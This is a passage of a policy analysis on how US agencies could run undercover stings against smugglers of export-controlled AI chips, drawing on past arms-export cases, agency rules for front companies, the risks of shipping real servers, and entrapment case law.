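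A harmless substitute can also lead agents back to a guilty seller. In an operation against a supplier of a mustard-gas ingredient, US Customs filled 430 drums with water and tracked them to Karachi, where an Iranian ship picked them up. The operation uncovered six other illegal shipments and led to the prosecution of three brokers and the Baltimore manufacturer, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Iran Got Water, Not Nerve Gas Ingredient*. This approach is more promising than a decoy seller for a case like Supermicro's, in which the suspects worked for the manufacturer. Agents with a good tip could have followed a shipment to the company that repacked the servers.

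### Agents who posed as buyers

In the best-known arms stings, the decoys posed as buyers rather than sellers. The Drug Enforcement Administration sent informants to two major arms dealers, Monzer al-Kassar, a Syrian living in Spain, and Viktor Bout, a Russian. The informants claimed to represent the FARC, a Colombian guerrilla group that the United States then listed as a terrorist organisation, and said they wanted weapons to use against Americans. Spanish police arrested al-Kassar in Madrid in June 2007, and Thai police arrested Bout in Bangkok in March 2008.

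Both men fought extradition, but a Thai appeals court ordered Bout's in August 2010, as The Moscow Times' *A Big Break for U.S. in Case of Viktor Bout* (2010) reported. American juries convicted both of conspiring to kill Americans, among other charges, and an appeals court upheld the convictions. Al-Kassar was sentenced to 30 years and Bout to 25. The United States released Bout in 2022 in exchange for the basketball player Brittney Griner.

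Much of the prosecution's case in both stings depended on the false flag. Because the guerrilla customer was invented, the informants could choose a story that made the sale a serious American crime, then record whether the dealer agreed. A decoy buyer of AI chips would have the same advantage, because a dealer who has heard the agent name a customer in Beijing can hardly claim not to have known where the chips were going. A decoy seller lacks this advantage because they have to wait for the customer to mention China.

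Police in Georgia and Moldova have used undercover buyers to find stolen nuclear material. In 2006, Georgian police arrested Oleg Khintsagov, a Russian trader who had brought about 80 grams of highly enriched uranium to Tbilisi to sell to an undercover agent. Critics say such stings may create the demand they detect. If only police are offering large sums for uranium, their offers could encourage someone to steal it, and the number of arrests would reflect police activity more than terrorists' interest in a bomb.

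Defenders of these stings reply that the uranium was real and had already been taken from a facility, so it was better for the police to buy it than to leave it in circulation. This is a good answer if the seller had the material before hearing of the buyer, but less convincing if a rumour of rich buyers came first.

The objection has less force against decoy chip sellers, who offer fake supply in a market where prices and resellers' advertisements already show real demand. It applies better to decoy buyers, because an agent who offers a struggling but honest dealer twice the normal price for forty servers may turn that dealer into a smuggler.

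The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which investigates federal programmes for Congress, avoided this problem in an undercover test because it was not trying to convict anyone. For GAO's *Military and Dual-Use Technology* (2009), investigators used invented people, a fake company and American mailboxes to order sensitive goods from manufacturers and distributors. They obtained 12 types, including night-vision scopes and the kind of switch Karni had ordered. Seven of the 12 had already featured in criminal cases over illegal exports, according to the Arms Control Association's *GAO Finds Gap in U.S. Export Controls*.

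Nextgov's *Sensitive military technology easily bought and sent to foreign countries* (2009) reported that the sellers asked only for signed forms promising the buyer would not misuse the goods, and that the law didn't require them to do more for a domestic sale. GAO then mailed dummy versions of some items to a country known for transshipment, and they left the United States undetected. Gregory Kutz, who presented the findings, concluded that the government had to stop illegal buyers at the point of sale, because it was unlikely to catch the goods on their way out.

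A similar test of server dealers would be cheap, but the fake customer would have to show some of BIS's warning signs, because a purely domestic sale breaks no export rule. Investigators would also have to record how many dealers refused to sell, because successful purchases alone can't show whether careless dealers are common or rare.

### What carries over to AI chips

The sums in these older cases were tiny by the standards of the chip trade.

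| Buyer | Goods | Value of the order |
|---|---|---|
| Euromac | 85 capacitors | $10,490 |
| Ardebili | 1,000 radar chips | $90,000 |
| Tso | Microchips | $550,000 |
| Lui | 27 AI servers | $7.6 million |
| English, first order | 750 servers | About $170 million |

An agency would find it much harder to stage a convincing handover of servers than of radar chips. One of Lui's servers cost about $280,000, nearly three times the wholesale price of all 1,000 radar chips. Ardebili could examine his purchase on a hotel table, while the Gatekeeper buyers sent six inspectors and three lorries. An agency posing as a server seller would therefore have more reason to end the operation once the buyer had paid a deposit.

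Large orders make the deposit better evidence, because a buyer who sends a decoy a large sum is plainly serious. Ardebili put down about 3 per cent of the price of his radar chips, while English paid more than $20 million, or about 12 per cent, towards the first order.

Chip stings would also have to move faster, closer to the five months of the Karni investigation than the three years spent on Ardebili. Iran needed parts for fighter jets that the United States had sold it decades earlier, so the parts Ardebili wanted in 2004 were still useful to him in 2007. AI chips lose their appeal within a few years, and export rules change too. A dealer who began offering H200s in 2024 would have found by January 2026 that BIS was willing to consider licensing their export directly to China.

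The number of suppliers determines who hears about a suspicious order. Only one American company made krytrons, another type of switch that the Iraqis wanted from CSI, so Customs knew whom to recruit. PerkinElmer was one of the few makers of spark gaps. Nvidia has a similarly strong position in chip design, but many of the dealers further down the supply chain will never report a suspicious order.

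BIS could partly make up for this by copying the referral that started the Ardebili case. A dealer about to refuse an odd order could pass the customer to a decoy. For instance, when the California seller became suspicious of English in January 2024, it could have suggested trying another company, which would have been the decoy. The decoy would then start with a buyer whom a real dealer already distrusted, and would not need to advertise.

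Investigators may also be able to reach smugglers through servicing, though the older stings offer no close parallel. Mother Jones reports that in the 1990s Iraqi hospitals could get a new spark gap only by sending back the used one, which helped inspectors confirm that none were missing. AI chips also fail, and at the rate that Avellar and Grunewald cite for an American computing centre, a buyer with 40 servers of eight chips each would need to replace one or two chips a year. A smuggler can't easily send the failed chips to the manufacturer with a true return address.

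An agent who offered spare parts and repairs could therefore stay in touch with a buyer long after the sale, and could meet people who had bought their servers elsewhere, including from corrupt insiders. A broken chip might also have a serial number that could be traced to its first owner. None of the published chip cases involved a decoy repairer, and such a decoy would be of little use against owners who can get repairs inside China.

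Buyers who stay in China are the hardest to reach. Three Iraqi engineers charged in the Euromac case were believed to be in Iraq when the indictment came out. Khan remained in Pakistan after his 2005 indictment, and investigators complained that the State Department had stopped them from going there to interview him. ICE caught Ardebili only because he accepted an invitation abroad. Chinese customers have even less need to travel, since they can send a broker.

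However, agents can often arrest those brokers without luring them to another country. Hsu, Yuan and Lui, for example, all did business in the United States. A decoy chip seller would therefore probably catch go-betweens like Daghir, but not their customers, who would stay in their home countries. The best target would be a broker who buys for several Chinese customers and, like Ardebili, keeps records of all of them.

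## Getting approval and controlling the goods and money

An undercover agent who offers a broker forty servers for delivery to Shenzhen is arranging a deal that would normally be a crime. The agent also needs an office, a company name and a bank account, but federal agencies can't ordinarily create companies or keep the money they earn. Before anyone contacts a buyer, officials have to decide which agency will run the front company, whether it will use real servers and, if so, whose, and when agents will stop the deal.

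### Who may run a front company

BIS has the most direct authority, and it doesn't need a new law to open a server dealership as a front. The enforcement section of the Export Control Reform Act, the U.S. Code's *§ 4820. Enforcement*, exempts its undercover work from the usual rules on money and property. The Commerce Department can lease premises in the United States, set up or buy companies, and run them "on a commercial basis" to investigate export violations. It can keep its undercover funds in ordinary banks and spend a front's proceeds on the operation's necessary and reasonable expenses, but anything left over goes to the Treasury.

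Homeland Security Investigations relies on an older law, the U.S. Code's *§ 2081. Undercover investigative operations of Customs Service*, which Congress passed in 1986, before the Customs Service's investigators became part of ICE. The powers are similar, but the supervision is stricter. A senior official must certify in writing that the operation needs its exemptions from the normal rules. If an exempt operation takes in more than $50,000 or spends more than $150,000 besides salaries, the agency must audit it and report to Congress within 180 days after it closes. The sale of a single AI server would pass the first threshold. An operation only counts as closed when both the undercover work and the trials are over, so Congress might wait years for the audit.

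The Commerce law requires no such audit. It mentions certification once, without naming the official who must certify. It also allows BIS to deposit its own undercover funds in a bank but, unlike the customs law, doesn't expressly mention depositing the proceeds. Lawyers should settle whether BIS can do so before a buyer wires a deposit as large as English's $20 million. One solution would be for Homeland Security Investigations to run the front, with a team that includes BIS agents who know the chip rules.

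The FBI can run front companies too, under the Department of Justice's *Attorney General's Guidelines on Federal Bureau of Investigation Undercover Operations*. Attorney General John Ashcroft signed the guidelines in the early 2000s, so some of the limits may have changed since.

The two statutes waive rules about money and property but not the criminal law, so agents need permission from their own agency to take part in a crime. The FBI allows it only if agents need it to obtain evidence that they can't reasonably get another way, to keep their cover, or to prevent death or serious injury. Homeland Security Investigations' training guide *Undercover Operations* (2019) distinguishes acts that are wrong in themselves, such as violence, from acts that are crimes only because a law forbids them. Agents may sometimes commit the second kind, which seems to include an unlicensed chip sale.

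ICE's *Undercover Operations Handbook* (2008) gives general permission for controlled deliveries of contraband that "will not enter the commerce of the United States". That condition makes sense for smuggled imports such as cocaine, but it offers little protection when chips are being exported, because a shipment that agents lose in Shenzhen would still meet it. Agents who want to ship real chips should therefore get specific approval.

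### Getting permission

The head of an FBI field office can approve an undercover operation for six months, renew it once, and spend up to $50,000. A decoy chip dealer would exceed this authority almost immediately. If agents expect to lease an office or put a buyer's deposit in a bank, they must apply to headquarters. If they expect to run a front company, commit a felony, or supply goods that are essential to a crime and that the suspect couldn't reasonably get elsewhere, their application also goes to a review committee of FBI officials and Justice Department lawyers, which can recommend approval only by consensus. If the operation carries a significant risk of financial loss, as one with real servers probably does, the FBI's director, deputy director or a designated executive assistant director must decide whether to approve it.

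The application describes the cover, the suspected crime, the expected costs and any people known to be involved. It also includes a letter from a federal prosecutor who has reviewed the plan, agrees that it is legal, and will prosecute any good case it produces. Headquarters approves no more than six months at a time, and agents who want longer must describe their results or explain why they have none. On that schedule, a three-year operation like the one against Ardebili would need approval six times.

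| | BIS | Homeland Security Investigations | FBI |
|---|---|---|---|
| May it run a front company? | Yes, under the 2018 Act | Yes, with written certification | Yes, after committee review |
| May it spend the proceeds? | On the operation's expenses | On the operation's expenses | On the operation's expenses, with headquarters approval |
| What can a field office approve? | No rule in the statute | Simpler operations of less than six months | Six months, renewable once, and $50,000 |
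| Who reviews it afterwards? | The Comptroller General learns of the disposal of any front worth over $50,000 | Auditors, then Congress | The committee reports on approvals to the attorney general each year |

In 2008, ICE's approval process was monthly. A field office wrote a proposal, which needed written support from a US attorney and from ICE's own lawyers. Headquarters staff checked it on the first Wednesday of the month, a review committee voted on the third Wednesday, and the director of investigations then decided. An office that just missed a first Wednesday would have waited six or seven weeks for a vote. In urgent cases, headquarters generally answered within two business days and could approve 30 days of work, with one extension.

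Seven weeks is too long to wait for approval if a dealer has just refused a suspicious order and wants to pass the customer on. In Operation Gatekeeper, agents had only two days' notice of the warehouse inspection. An agency that wants referrals should therefore get its front approved before it has a particular buyer in mind. The FBI and ICE rules seem to allow this, since they require agents to name suspects only as far as they know them.

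Local US attorneys can sign the letter of support but can't start a case under the Export Control Reform Act on their own. *National Security*, a chapter of the Department of Justice's manual for prosecutors, requires express approval from the department's National Security Division. Prosecutors must also consult the division's export control section before an arrest, a search warrant, an indictment or a plea agreement. The smuggling statute isn't on the manual's list of national security laws, but prosecutors must consult the section about any case that affects national security, and an AI chip case almost certainly does.

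The division's lawyers should see the plan before the first contact with a buyer and agree on what evidence they would need. Otherwise, investigators could spend a year on a buyer whom the division then declines to prosecute. If servers are about to leave the country and there is no time to ask the division, the Department of Justice lets the US attorney do whatever is necessary to prevent the crime, which often means seizing the goods.

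These procedures seem to have worked reasonably well at the FBI. In *The Federal Bureau of Investigation's Compliance with the Attorney General's Investigative Guidelines* (2005), the Department of Justice Office of the Inspector General found comparatively few breaches of the undercover rules, but many problems with how the FBI handled informants. The undercover rules don't automatically cover an operation that uses only informants, such as a real dealer who sells to smugglers on the FBI's behalf. Officials can still refer such a plan to the review committee, and they probably should with millions of dollars of servers involved.

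### What a server company would provide

A chip designer, server maker or dealer could help by having its sales staff refer suspicious customers, letting an agent use its name, or confirming that the front is a genuine reseller. It could also supply price lists, specifications and the servers themselves, and its employees could later testify about what the buyer ordered.

Agents should ask a company before they use its name. At the FBI, falsely describing a third party's involvement without that party's knowledge or consent is a reason for committee review. An agent who invented a supply deal with Nvidia would probably need approval for that alone.

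The company can't simply donate ten servers. As ICE explains, a federal agency may not accept gifts that add to its budget unless Congress has allowed it. ICE may be reluctant to ask Congress, partly because donors might appear to be influencing prosecutions. A field office that wants to accept a gift must state the donor's dealings with the department, the gift's market value and the reason ICE isn't paying. The request then goes to the head of ICE. A donation would look even worse at BIS, which might be deciding on the same company's applications to sell H200s to China. The agency could avoid most of these problems by paying a normal price or rent.

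A company that lends servers will want to know who pays if they disappear. ICE usually can't promise to cover whatever a helper loses, because federal law forbids open-ended financial commitments. Certified undercover operations can sometimes get an exemption, but the committee has to review it. ICE lets a front buy only minimal insurance to help maintain its cover, not insurance to protect the government from losses. The simplest solution is a written agreement that sets a fixed maximum payment and that headquarters approves before the servers leave the company's warehouse.

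The company also faces legal risk. *50 U.S.C. § 4819* makes it unlawful to commit an export violation, cause one or conspire in one. A sales manager who knowingly ships servers to a smuggler because an agent asked by telephone will have little evidence of that request if the agent later gives a different account of the call. The company should get written authority that identifies the shipment and how far it may go.

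A company may also discover its own violations while helping. Under the Department of Justice's December 2019 policy, a company that promptly reports a possibly willful export violation, cooperates fully and fixes the cause can normally expect to avoid prosecution and a fine. It still has to give up its profits from the violation, and repeated violations or the knowing involvement of senior managers can bring a harsher outcome. The company must report to the department's National Security Division, because a report made only to BIS doesn't qualify.

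The department used this kind of leniency in April 2025, when it announced that it would not prosecute the Universities Space Research Association, according to *DOJ Declines Prosecution of Company for Employee's Unlawful Export* (2025). A former employee of the association had knowingly sent controlled aviation software to a Chinese university on the Entity List. But a server maker that helped with a sting against a customer while hiding a crime by its own staff could still face charges.

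The commercial risks are harder to cover in a contract. Customers may resent having dealt with a company that lets federal agents use its name, and staff who know about the operation could reveal it. The agency should tell as few people as possible, but those people need the authority to stop an ordinary salesperson from refusing the buyer or shipping real servers by mistake.

### Four choices about the goods

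If a broker ordered ten servers with eight chips each, the order would cost about $2.8 million at $280,000 per server, the average price in one of Lui's orders. Lui's alleged purchases date from 2023 and 2024, and newer models may cost considerably more. Each extra $100,000 per server would add $1 million to the order.

The cheapest option is to run the sting without any goods. The agents negotiate, collect the false end-user certificate and the deposit, and arrest the broker before delivery. Prosecutors can still charge conspiracy, as they did with Zheng, Kelly and English. A deposit of 12 per cent, the share that English paid on the first order, would be about $336,000. The deposit is good evidence that the broker is serious, but it doesn't prove where the servers were going. The agents also learn little about who would have collected and forwarded the servers.

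Dummy servers can reveal those people. The agents ship empty machines of the right size and weight, then watch who picks them up, who relabels them and where they go. As with the water that customs agents sent to Iran, nothing valuable is lost if the agents lose track of the shipment. The broker hasn't exported any restricted chips, so prosecutors would charge an attempt or a conspiracy instead.

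The agents could also mix real hardware with the dummies, as they did with the ten working radar chips among Ardebili's thousand. One real server and nine dummies would put $280,000 at risk instead of $2.8 million. If the agents kept the real server in their own showroom, the risk would be close to zero.

Disabled chips are real chips that no longer work, like the switches that PerkinElmer sent to Karni. They carry genuine labels and serial numbers, so they are more convincing than an empty box. They needn't cost much, because the manufacturer could supply chips that have already failed. At the failure rate that Avellar and Grunewald cite, about nine in every 2,000 a year, roughly 18,000 chips in use would produce the 80 failures needed for ten servers within a year. Disabling working chips instead could destroy most of the $2.8 million.

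Disabled chips have two drawbacks. If the agents lose the shipment, someone may salvage the memory and other parts, or repair some of the chips. Also, BIS defines restricted chips largely by their performance, so a defence lawyer could argue that a disabled chip doesn't meet the definition and needs no licence. Prosecutors could respond by charging the attempt, as they would with dummies.

A controlled delivery of real chips offers the most evidence. Agents can document a completed export and might identify the final customer, but they might also lose the whole shipment. If the shipment has a one-in-five chance of disappearing, the expected loss is $560,000 and 16 working chips. Smuggled chips can resell for up to twice the manufacturer's price, so a lost shipment could also give the smuggling network goods worth up to $5.6 million in China.

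| Goods | Evidence gained | Money at risk | Harm if agents lose the shipment |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Order, false papers and deposit | Cost of the front | None, since nothing ships |
| Dummies | Also the people who collect, store and forward the goods | Empty machines and freight | Very little, apart from the agents' cover |
| Disabled chips | The same, with genuine serial numbers | Little for failed chips, most of $2.8 million for good ones | Spare parts, and perhaps some repaired chips |
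| Real chips | Possibly a completed export and the final customer | $2.8 million, less what the buyer has paid | 80 working chips for the smugglers |

The financial risk can fall while the security risk rises. If the broker pays the full $2.8 million in advance, the government loses no money when the servers disappear, but it has sold 80 working chips to a smuggler. An agency that looks only at its budget could mistake this sale for a success.

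Most operations would probably do best with no goods, or with dummies if the agents want to map the network. Real servers make sense within the United States. The agents could let them travel from a dealer in California to a forwarder's warehouse in New Jersey, see who repacks them, and seize them before they reach the port. If the shipment has to go abroad, dummies are much safer, because police can't complete a controlled delivery in China unless the Chinese authorities agree to make the arrests.

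### Operation Fast and Furious

The best-known American failure of this kind began in October 2009, when a gun shop told the Phoenix office of the Bureau of Alcohol, Tobacco, Firearms and Explosives (ATF) that four people had bought several AK-47-style rifles. Agents soon believed that the buyers were acting for a network that supplied Mexican drug cartels. Hoping to reach the network's leaders, the agents let the purchases continue without arresting the buyers or seizing the guns.

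The *Statement of Michael E. Horowitz, Inspector General, U.S. Department of Justice* (Horowitz, 2012) describes the results. The suspects bought over 2,000 guns for about $1.5 million in cash, and agents seized only about 100. In January 2010, one man bought three rifles from a Phoenix-area shop. ATF had identified him as a suspect two months earlier and learned of the purchase within three days, but made no effort to find him or the rifles. That December, police found two of the three rifles at the scene of the fatal shooting of a US border agent, Brian Terry. ATF arrested the buyer the next day.

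Agents call this letting guns "walk". In a controlled delivery, by contrast, agents make arrests or seize the goods when the goods change hands. ATF's agents could not reliably track how the guns crossed into Mexico or what happened to them there. At ATF's recovery rate for guns, agents would get back four of the 80 chips in the ten-server example.

Prosecutors indicted 20 people in the operation, and 14 had pleaded guilty by September 2012. But Horowitz found that agents and prosecutors had held back even when they had enough evidence to act, and that no one responsible for the case in Phoenix had seriously questioned this strategy. ATF's deputy director asked for an exit strategy, but the agency never carried it out. ATF also resisted ICE's attempts to investigate, although ICE had the main responsibility for policing illegal gun exports and ATF was short of staff.

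Agents running a chip operation would face the same temptation to let one more shipment go because it might lead to someone important. The harm would also be harder to see. Police can trace a rifle found at a murder scene back to the shop, but 80 chips could run in a Chinese data centre for years without the US government finding out. The approval should therefore state in advance how many real chips may leave the agents' control, preferably none, and where officers will seize the rest. Someone outside the investigation should have the power to enforce that limit. Reviews every six months are too slow for this, since smugglers in the Supermicro case allegedly moved $510 million of servers in about three weeks.

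Horowitz also criticised ATF's use of cooperating gun dealers. Agents stressed how valuable the dealers' help was and asked for more help of a kind that the dealers could give only by completing sales, which gave them the impression that ATF wanted the sales to continue. ATF also regulates gun dealers, and Horowitz saw a potential conflict between regulating them and relying on them in an investigation. BIS has a similar conflict with chip companies. A chip dealer who needs a licence from BIS may find it hard to refuse a request from BIS agents, and may assume that any sale the agents know about is lawful. It would help if a different agency handled the dealer.

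### Sabotage is a different kind of operation

If agents can ship disabled chips, they could in principle ship chips that do damage. In September 2024, thousands of pagers used by members of Hezbollah, the Lebanese armed group, exploded in Lebanon and Syria, killing and injuring both members and bystanders. Israel had secretly arranged for the group to buy pagers with explosives inside. The sellers were decoys in a sense, but they wanted to kill and injure the buyers, not gather evidence against them.

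American agents couldn't get an attack with booby-trapped goods approved as an undercover investigation, because the FBI and ICE both forbid undercover agents to take part in violence except to defend themselves or others. Such an attack would also raise questions under the laws of war, which restrict explosives hidden in harmless-looking portable objects. If the United States wanted to conceal its role, the president would normally have to approve the operation under the covert action statute and inform the congressional intelligence committees.

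Chips that quietly produce wrong results would be less violent, but a sting shouldn't use them either. They wouldn't add to the evidence that the buyer broke export law, and a defence lawyer would ask what else the government had tampered with. Smuggled chips also pass through resellers, so a sabotaged one could end up in a hospital. Lawful customers might begin to doubt their own chips, which would give Nvidia and the server makers a strong reason to stop helping.

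Substitute goods count as harmless when they could not hurt anyone who receives them. A server with a dead chip meets that test if it is safe to plug in. A server that agents know could catch fire does not, even if they only meant to disable it. An engineer should therefore check every dummy and disabled server before it leaves the agents' hands, because they may never get it back.

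## Making an offer that survives an entrapment defence

If agents have recorded a buyer ordering servers for Shenzhen, the buyer can hardly deny placing the order, so entrapment is the more promising defence. A jury that accepts it will acquit however clear the recordings are, which makes the agents' first few messages very important.

### Inducement and predisposition

Entrapment has two elements: the government induced the crime, and the defendant was not predisposed to commit it. In *United States v. Mayfield*, Sykes (2014) defined both elements for the Seventh Circuit, the federal appeals court for Illinois, Indiana and Wisconsin.

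Inducement requires conduct that creates a risk that someone who would otherwise have obeyed the law will commit the crime, such as repeated persuasion, threats, appeals to friendship or need, or a reward larger than the crime usually brings. An agent doesn't induce a crime merely by making the first approach, suggesting the crime or offering an ordinary chance to commit it.

People are predisposed if they were ready and willing to commit the crime and probably would have done so without the government's involvement. They are also predisposed if they actively wanted to commit it but hadn't found the means. Feeling tempted isn't enough. A previous conviction for a similar crime is evidence of predisposition but isn't conclusive.

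A defendant only has to point to some evidence of both elements of entrapment. The prosecution must then prove beyond reasonable doubt that one of them is missing, and usually tries to do so by showing that the defendant was predisposed to commit the crime. Prosecutors often ask the judge before trial to stop the defendant from presenting an entrapment defence to the jury. When deciding this, the judge must assume that the defendant's account is true.

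Leslie Mayfield said that a co-worker, secretly a paid informant, pestered him for weeks to help rob a drug gang's stash house. Mayfield had a conviction for armed carjacking but had found honest work, and he kept refusing. The informant gave him $180 to repair his car, then hinted that a street gang would want the debt repaid. Mayfield agreed, recruited a crew and turned up with guns. The trial judge barred the entrapment defence and sentenced him to 322 months. The appeals court ordered a new trial because a jury could have believed him.

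The Supreme Court developed this law over six decades. Five of its cases can be told briefly.

| Case | What happened | What the Court held |
|---|---|---|
| Sorrells (1932) | During Prohibition, an agent appealed to a fellow war veteran again and again until the man fetched him some whiskey. | The jury should have considered entrapment, because Congress didn't mean to punish otherwise innocent people whom officials lure into crime. |
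| Sherman (1958) | An informant who claimed to be in withdrawal repeatedly begged a recovering addict to get him heroin. | This was entrapment, and drug convictions five and nine years old didn't prove that the man was ready to sell. |
| Russell (1973) | An agent supplied methamphetamine makers with an ingredient that was hard to get. | Predisposition is the main question, and a predisposed defendant can't claim entrapment. |
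| Hampton (1976) | A man sold undercover agents heroin that, by his account, a government informant had given him. | Even if the government supplied the drugs, a predisposed defendant has no entrapment defence. |
| Mathews (1988) | A federal official took a loan from a businessman who was secretly helping the FBI. | A defendant may deny the crime and also claim entrapment. |

Russell and Hampton are the most useful cases for a decoy seller, because they mean that supplying the illegal goods is not in itself entrapment. Mathews helps the buyer, who can tell the jury that the servers were going to Bangkok and still argue that, if they were going to Shenzhen, the agent entrapped him. But claiming entrapment is risky. According to the archived prosecutors' manual, in the U.S. Department of Justice's *Entrapment*, the claim lets the prosecution use evidence of other crimes that a judge might otherwise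 exclude, so a buyer with earlier shipments to hide may prefer not to make it.

### Predisposition before the first contact

The most important case for planning a sting is the U.S. Supreme Court's *Jacobson v. United States* (1992). In 1984 Keith Jacobson, a Nebraska farmer, ordered two magazines containing photographs of nude boys, which was legal at the time. Within three months Congress made it a crime to receive sexually explicit pictures of children by post. Postal inspectors found Jacobson's name on the bookshop's mailing list. Over 26 months, two agencies wrote to him as five invented organisations and a fake pen pal, and used some of the letters to campaign against censorship. When he ordered an illegal magazine, agents delivered a copy and arrested him.

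The Court ruled five to four that Jacobson was entrapped. The majority accepted that he was predisposed by the time he placed the order, but found that prosecutors hadn't proved he was predisposed before the government first wrote to him. The letters might have made him willing. Justice O'Connor, dissenting, pointed out that agents had offered Jacobson illegal material only twice and that he had ordered it both times, without threats or pleading. The majority replied that if agents had simply made the offer and he had promptly accepted, the defence would probably not have reached the jury.

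An agent who spends a year befriending a broker before mentioning China therefore weakens the case, unless there is evidence of the broker's intentions from before they met. Having dealers refer suspicious customers has the further advantage of providing such evidence. The customer wrote to the dealer before any agent was involved, so nobody can blame the government for what the emails contain.

Jacobson also limits what prosecutors can infer from lawful business. The majority thought that most people obey the law even when they disapprove of it, so a willingness to do something legal doesn't show a willingness to do it once it is banned. This matters for chips because the rules keep changing. Until 19 November 2026, a Malaysian data centre could lawfully rent restricted chips to Chinese companies. If an owner did so in October and an agent talked them into an unlicensed deal the following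 January, the owner could argue that the earlier business doesn't show a willingness to break the law. Prosecutors would want more incriminating evidence from the earlier period, such as a false certificate.

O'Connor feared that agents would now need evidence against a suspect before making contact. The majority denied this and quoted FBI guidelines from 1980, which allowed agents to offer an inducement if they had some indication that the person was involved in similar crimes, or if they designed the opportunity so that the people it attracted were likely to be predisposed to commit the crime. A decoy dealer who waits for smugglers to get in touch fits the second condition.

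### Defendants who lacked the means

Some people are willing to commit a crime but could not do it alone. Posner (1994), in *United States v. Hollingsworth*, considered two such people, an orthodontist named Pickard and a farmer named Hollingsworth, who had set up as international bankers in Arkansas but had no customers. When Pickard advertised their unused Grenadan banking licence in USA Today, the only reply came from a customs agent posing as a criminal with cash to hide. They eventually laundered $200,000 for the agent, and a jury convicted both.

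The Seventh Circuit held that the agent had entrapped Pickard and Hollingsworth. Posner wrote that predisposition has a "positional" side, meaning that a defendant's training, job or contacts must make it likely that a real criminal would have drawn the defendant into crime if the government hadn't. A gun dealer is already in a position to sell guns illegally, so prosecutors need only show that the dealer was willing. Pickard and Hollingsworth had no underworld contacts and no working bank, and were about to go out of business.

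Posner limited the rule with two hypothetical cases. In one, agents buy a man a printing press, teach him to forge banknotes and hire his staff, so that all he has to do is press a button. The government's lawyer conceded that he would have a strong entrapment defence. In the other, a man has already decided to smuggle arms to Cuba and an agent tells him where to buy a boat. He has no entrapment defence, because he has already planned the crime and lacks only the means, which someone else might well have supplied.

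A server dealer or freight forwarder is much like Posner's gun dealer. A student with no money and no contacts in China is more like Pickard, especially if agents provide the servers, the front company and a customer in Shenzhen. Agents can avoid this problem by supplying only the servers and leaving the buyer to find the money, the forwarder and the customer.

Preis, in *Witch Doctors and Battleship Stalkers*, counts three federal appeals courts that rejected Posner's rule, including the Fifth Circuit, which covers Texas. But in 1998 the full Fifth Circuit declined to decide the point because the defendant had not raised it in time. Evidence that the buyer could have smuggled chips without help is still worth collecting, because it makes the buyer's willingness easier to believe.

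### Outrageous government conduct

Even a predisposed defendant can argue that the agents behaved so badly that a conviction would violate due process, the constitutional guarantee of fair legal procedure. In deciding this, the judge looks only at what the government did. The Supreme Court mentioned the possibility of such a defence in Russell, and in Hampton two justices whose votes the majority needed refused to rule it out.

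The due process argument suggested in *Hampton* almost never works, and one court called it "often raised but seldom saluted". Ambro (2007), in *United States v. Lakhani*, noted that the Third Circuit, which covers New Jersey and Pennsylvania, was the only appeals court to have found a violation on those grounds. It did so in *Twigg* (1978), where a government informant proposed setting up a methamphetamine laboratory, got the equipment, materials and premises with official help, and ran it. The two defendants did minor jobs on his instructions.

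A decoy seller would have to do far more than offer chips to match the government's involvement in Twigg. The closest equivalent would be an operation in which agents sold the servers, lent the buyer the money, wrote the false papers and posed as the Chinese customer. Such a plan would also be foolish because a jury might wonder what the defendant had contributed.

### Proving what the buyer meant to do

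The closest precedent for a decoy chip sale is *United States v. Hsu* (Motz 2004). In May 2001 the defendant, Eugene Hsu (not the Hsu in Operation Gatekeeper), phoned an American manufacturer on behalf of an associate in China to ask about a military encryption device. The manufacturer referred him to a sales company that was a customs front. Its "salesman" was an agent named Dan Supnick, apparently the same one who had posed as a CSI executive in the Euromac case.

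Hsu didn't know at first that the export was illegal. Supnick told him the next day that the device needed a licence and that the government would never grant one for China. He added, "off the record", that he would still sell if Hsu had a way to get the device out of the country. Hsu said he didn't want to do anything illegal, but he asked for a brochure and rang back more than two weeks later. Over the next three months, Supnick told him more than a dozen times that the export was against the law. A partner in Singapore brought in David Yang, a freight forwarder in California, who heard the same warnings. On 27 August Supnick sent Yang two devices, and agents arrested Hsu and Yang the next day, after the devices arrived.

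The warnings were evidence of willfulness, because the recordings showed the men being told that the export was illegal. It didn't matter that they had learned the law from an undercover agent. The warnings also undermined the claim of entrapment because, as Motz observed, they would probably have persuaded an innocent person to back out. The Fourth Circuit, which covers Maryland and Virginia, upheld the trial judge's refusal to let the jury consider the entrapment defence.

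This suggests a partial solution to the problem that front companies have every reason to hide the destination from their sellers. The agent can describe the export rule to every customer, as an honest dealer might, and ask whether the servers will leave the country. A buyer who then names Shenzhen has provided most of the evidence of intent. If the buyer instead lies and signs a false certificate, that is some evidence, but investigators have to get the rest by following the goods. The Hsu case concerned military goods under a different statute, but the chip rules also require willfulness, so the same approach should work.

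Prosecutors can charge a buyer with an attempt before any chips leave the country, even if the chips on offer were fake. They must prove that the buyer intended the crime and took a substantial step towards it, such as paying a deposit and sending a forwarder to collect the servers. Courts judge the buyer on the facts as the buyer believed them to be, so someone who thinks a crate contains H200s and tries to send it to China without a licence can be guilty even if the crate is full of scrap.

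The agents have to offer a product that would need an export licence. If they offered a gaming card that anyone may export, a buyer who wrongly thought the sale was illegal would not have attempted anything the law forbids. The quotation and invoice should therefore name the exact model and describe its performance.

Conspiracy is harder to prove if the buyer has dealt only with the government. A conspiracy needs at least two people who really intend the crime, and an agent is only pretending. The Fifth Circuit held in Sears v. United States (1965) that an agreement with a government informer alone isn't a conspiracy. This wasn't a problem in the later Hsu case, because Hsu, Yang and the man in Singapore had all agreed with one another.

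Most chip buyers need someone in China to receive the goods, so they usually have a real co-conspirator. But agents have to find evidence that this person agreed to the scheme. If an agency plays every other part in the deal, including the forwarder and the final customer, the buyer may have no real co-conspirator.

### The bribery sting that produced no convictions

In January 2010 the FBI arrested 22 sellers of military and police equipment, nearly all of them during a trade show in Las Vegas, for allegedly agreeing to pay bribes to win a $15 million contract to equip Gabon's presidential guard. No Gabonese official was involved. The sting was the first large undercover operation against foreign bribery, and the prosecutions failed completely.

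The first trial, of four defendants, ended with a hung jury. In the second, of six, the judge threw out the conspiracy charge, which freed one defendant. The jury acquitted two more and couldn't agree on the other three. In February 2012 prosecutors dropped the charges against the 16 people still facing trial, the Associated Press (2012) reported. The following month they dropped the cases against three people who had already pleaded guilty, according to NACDL (2012), an association of defence lawyers.

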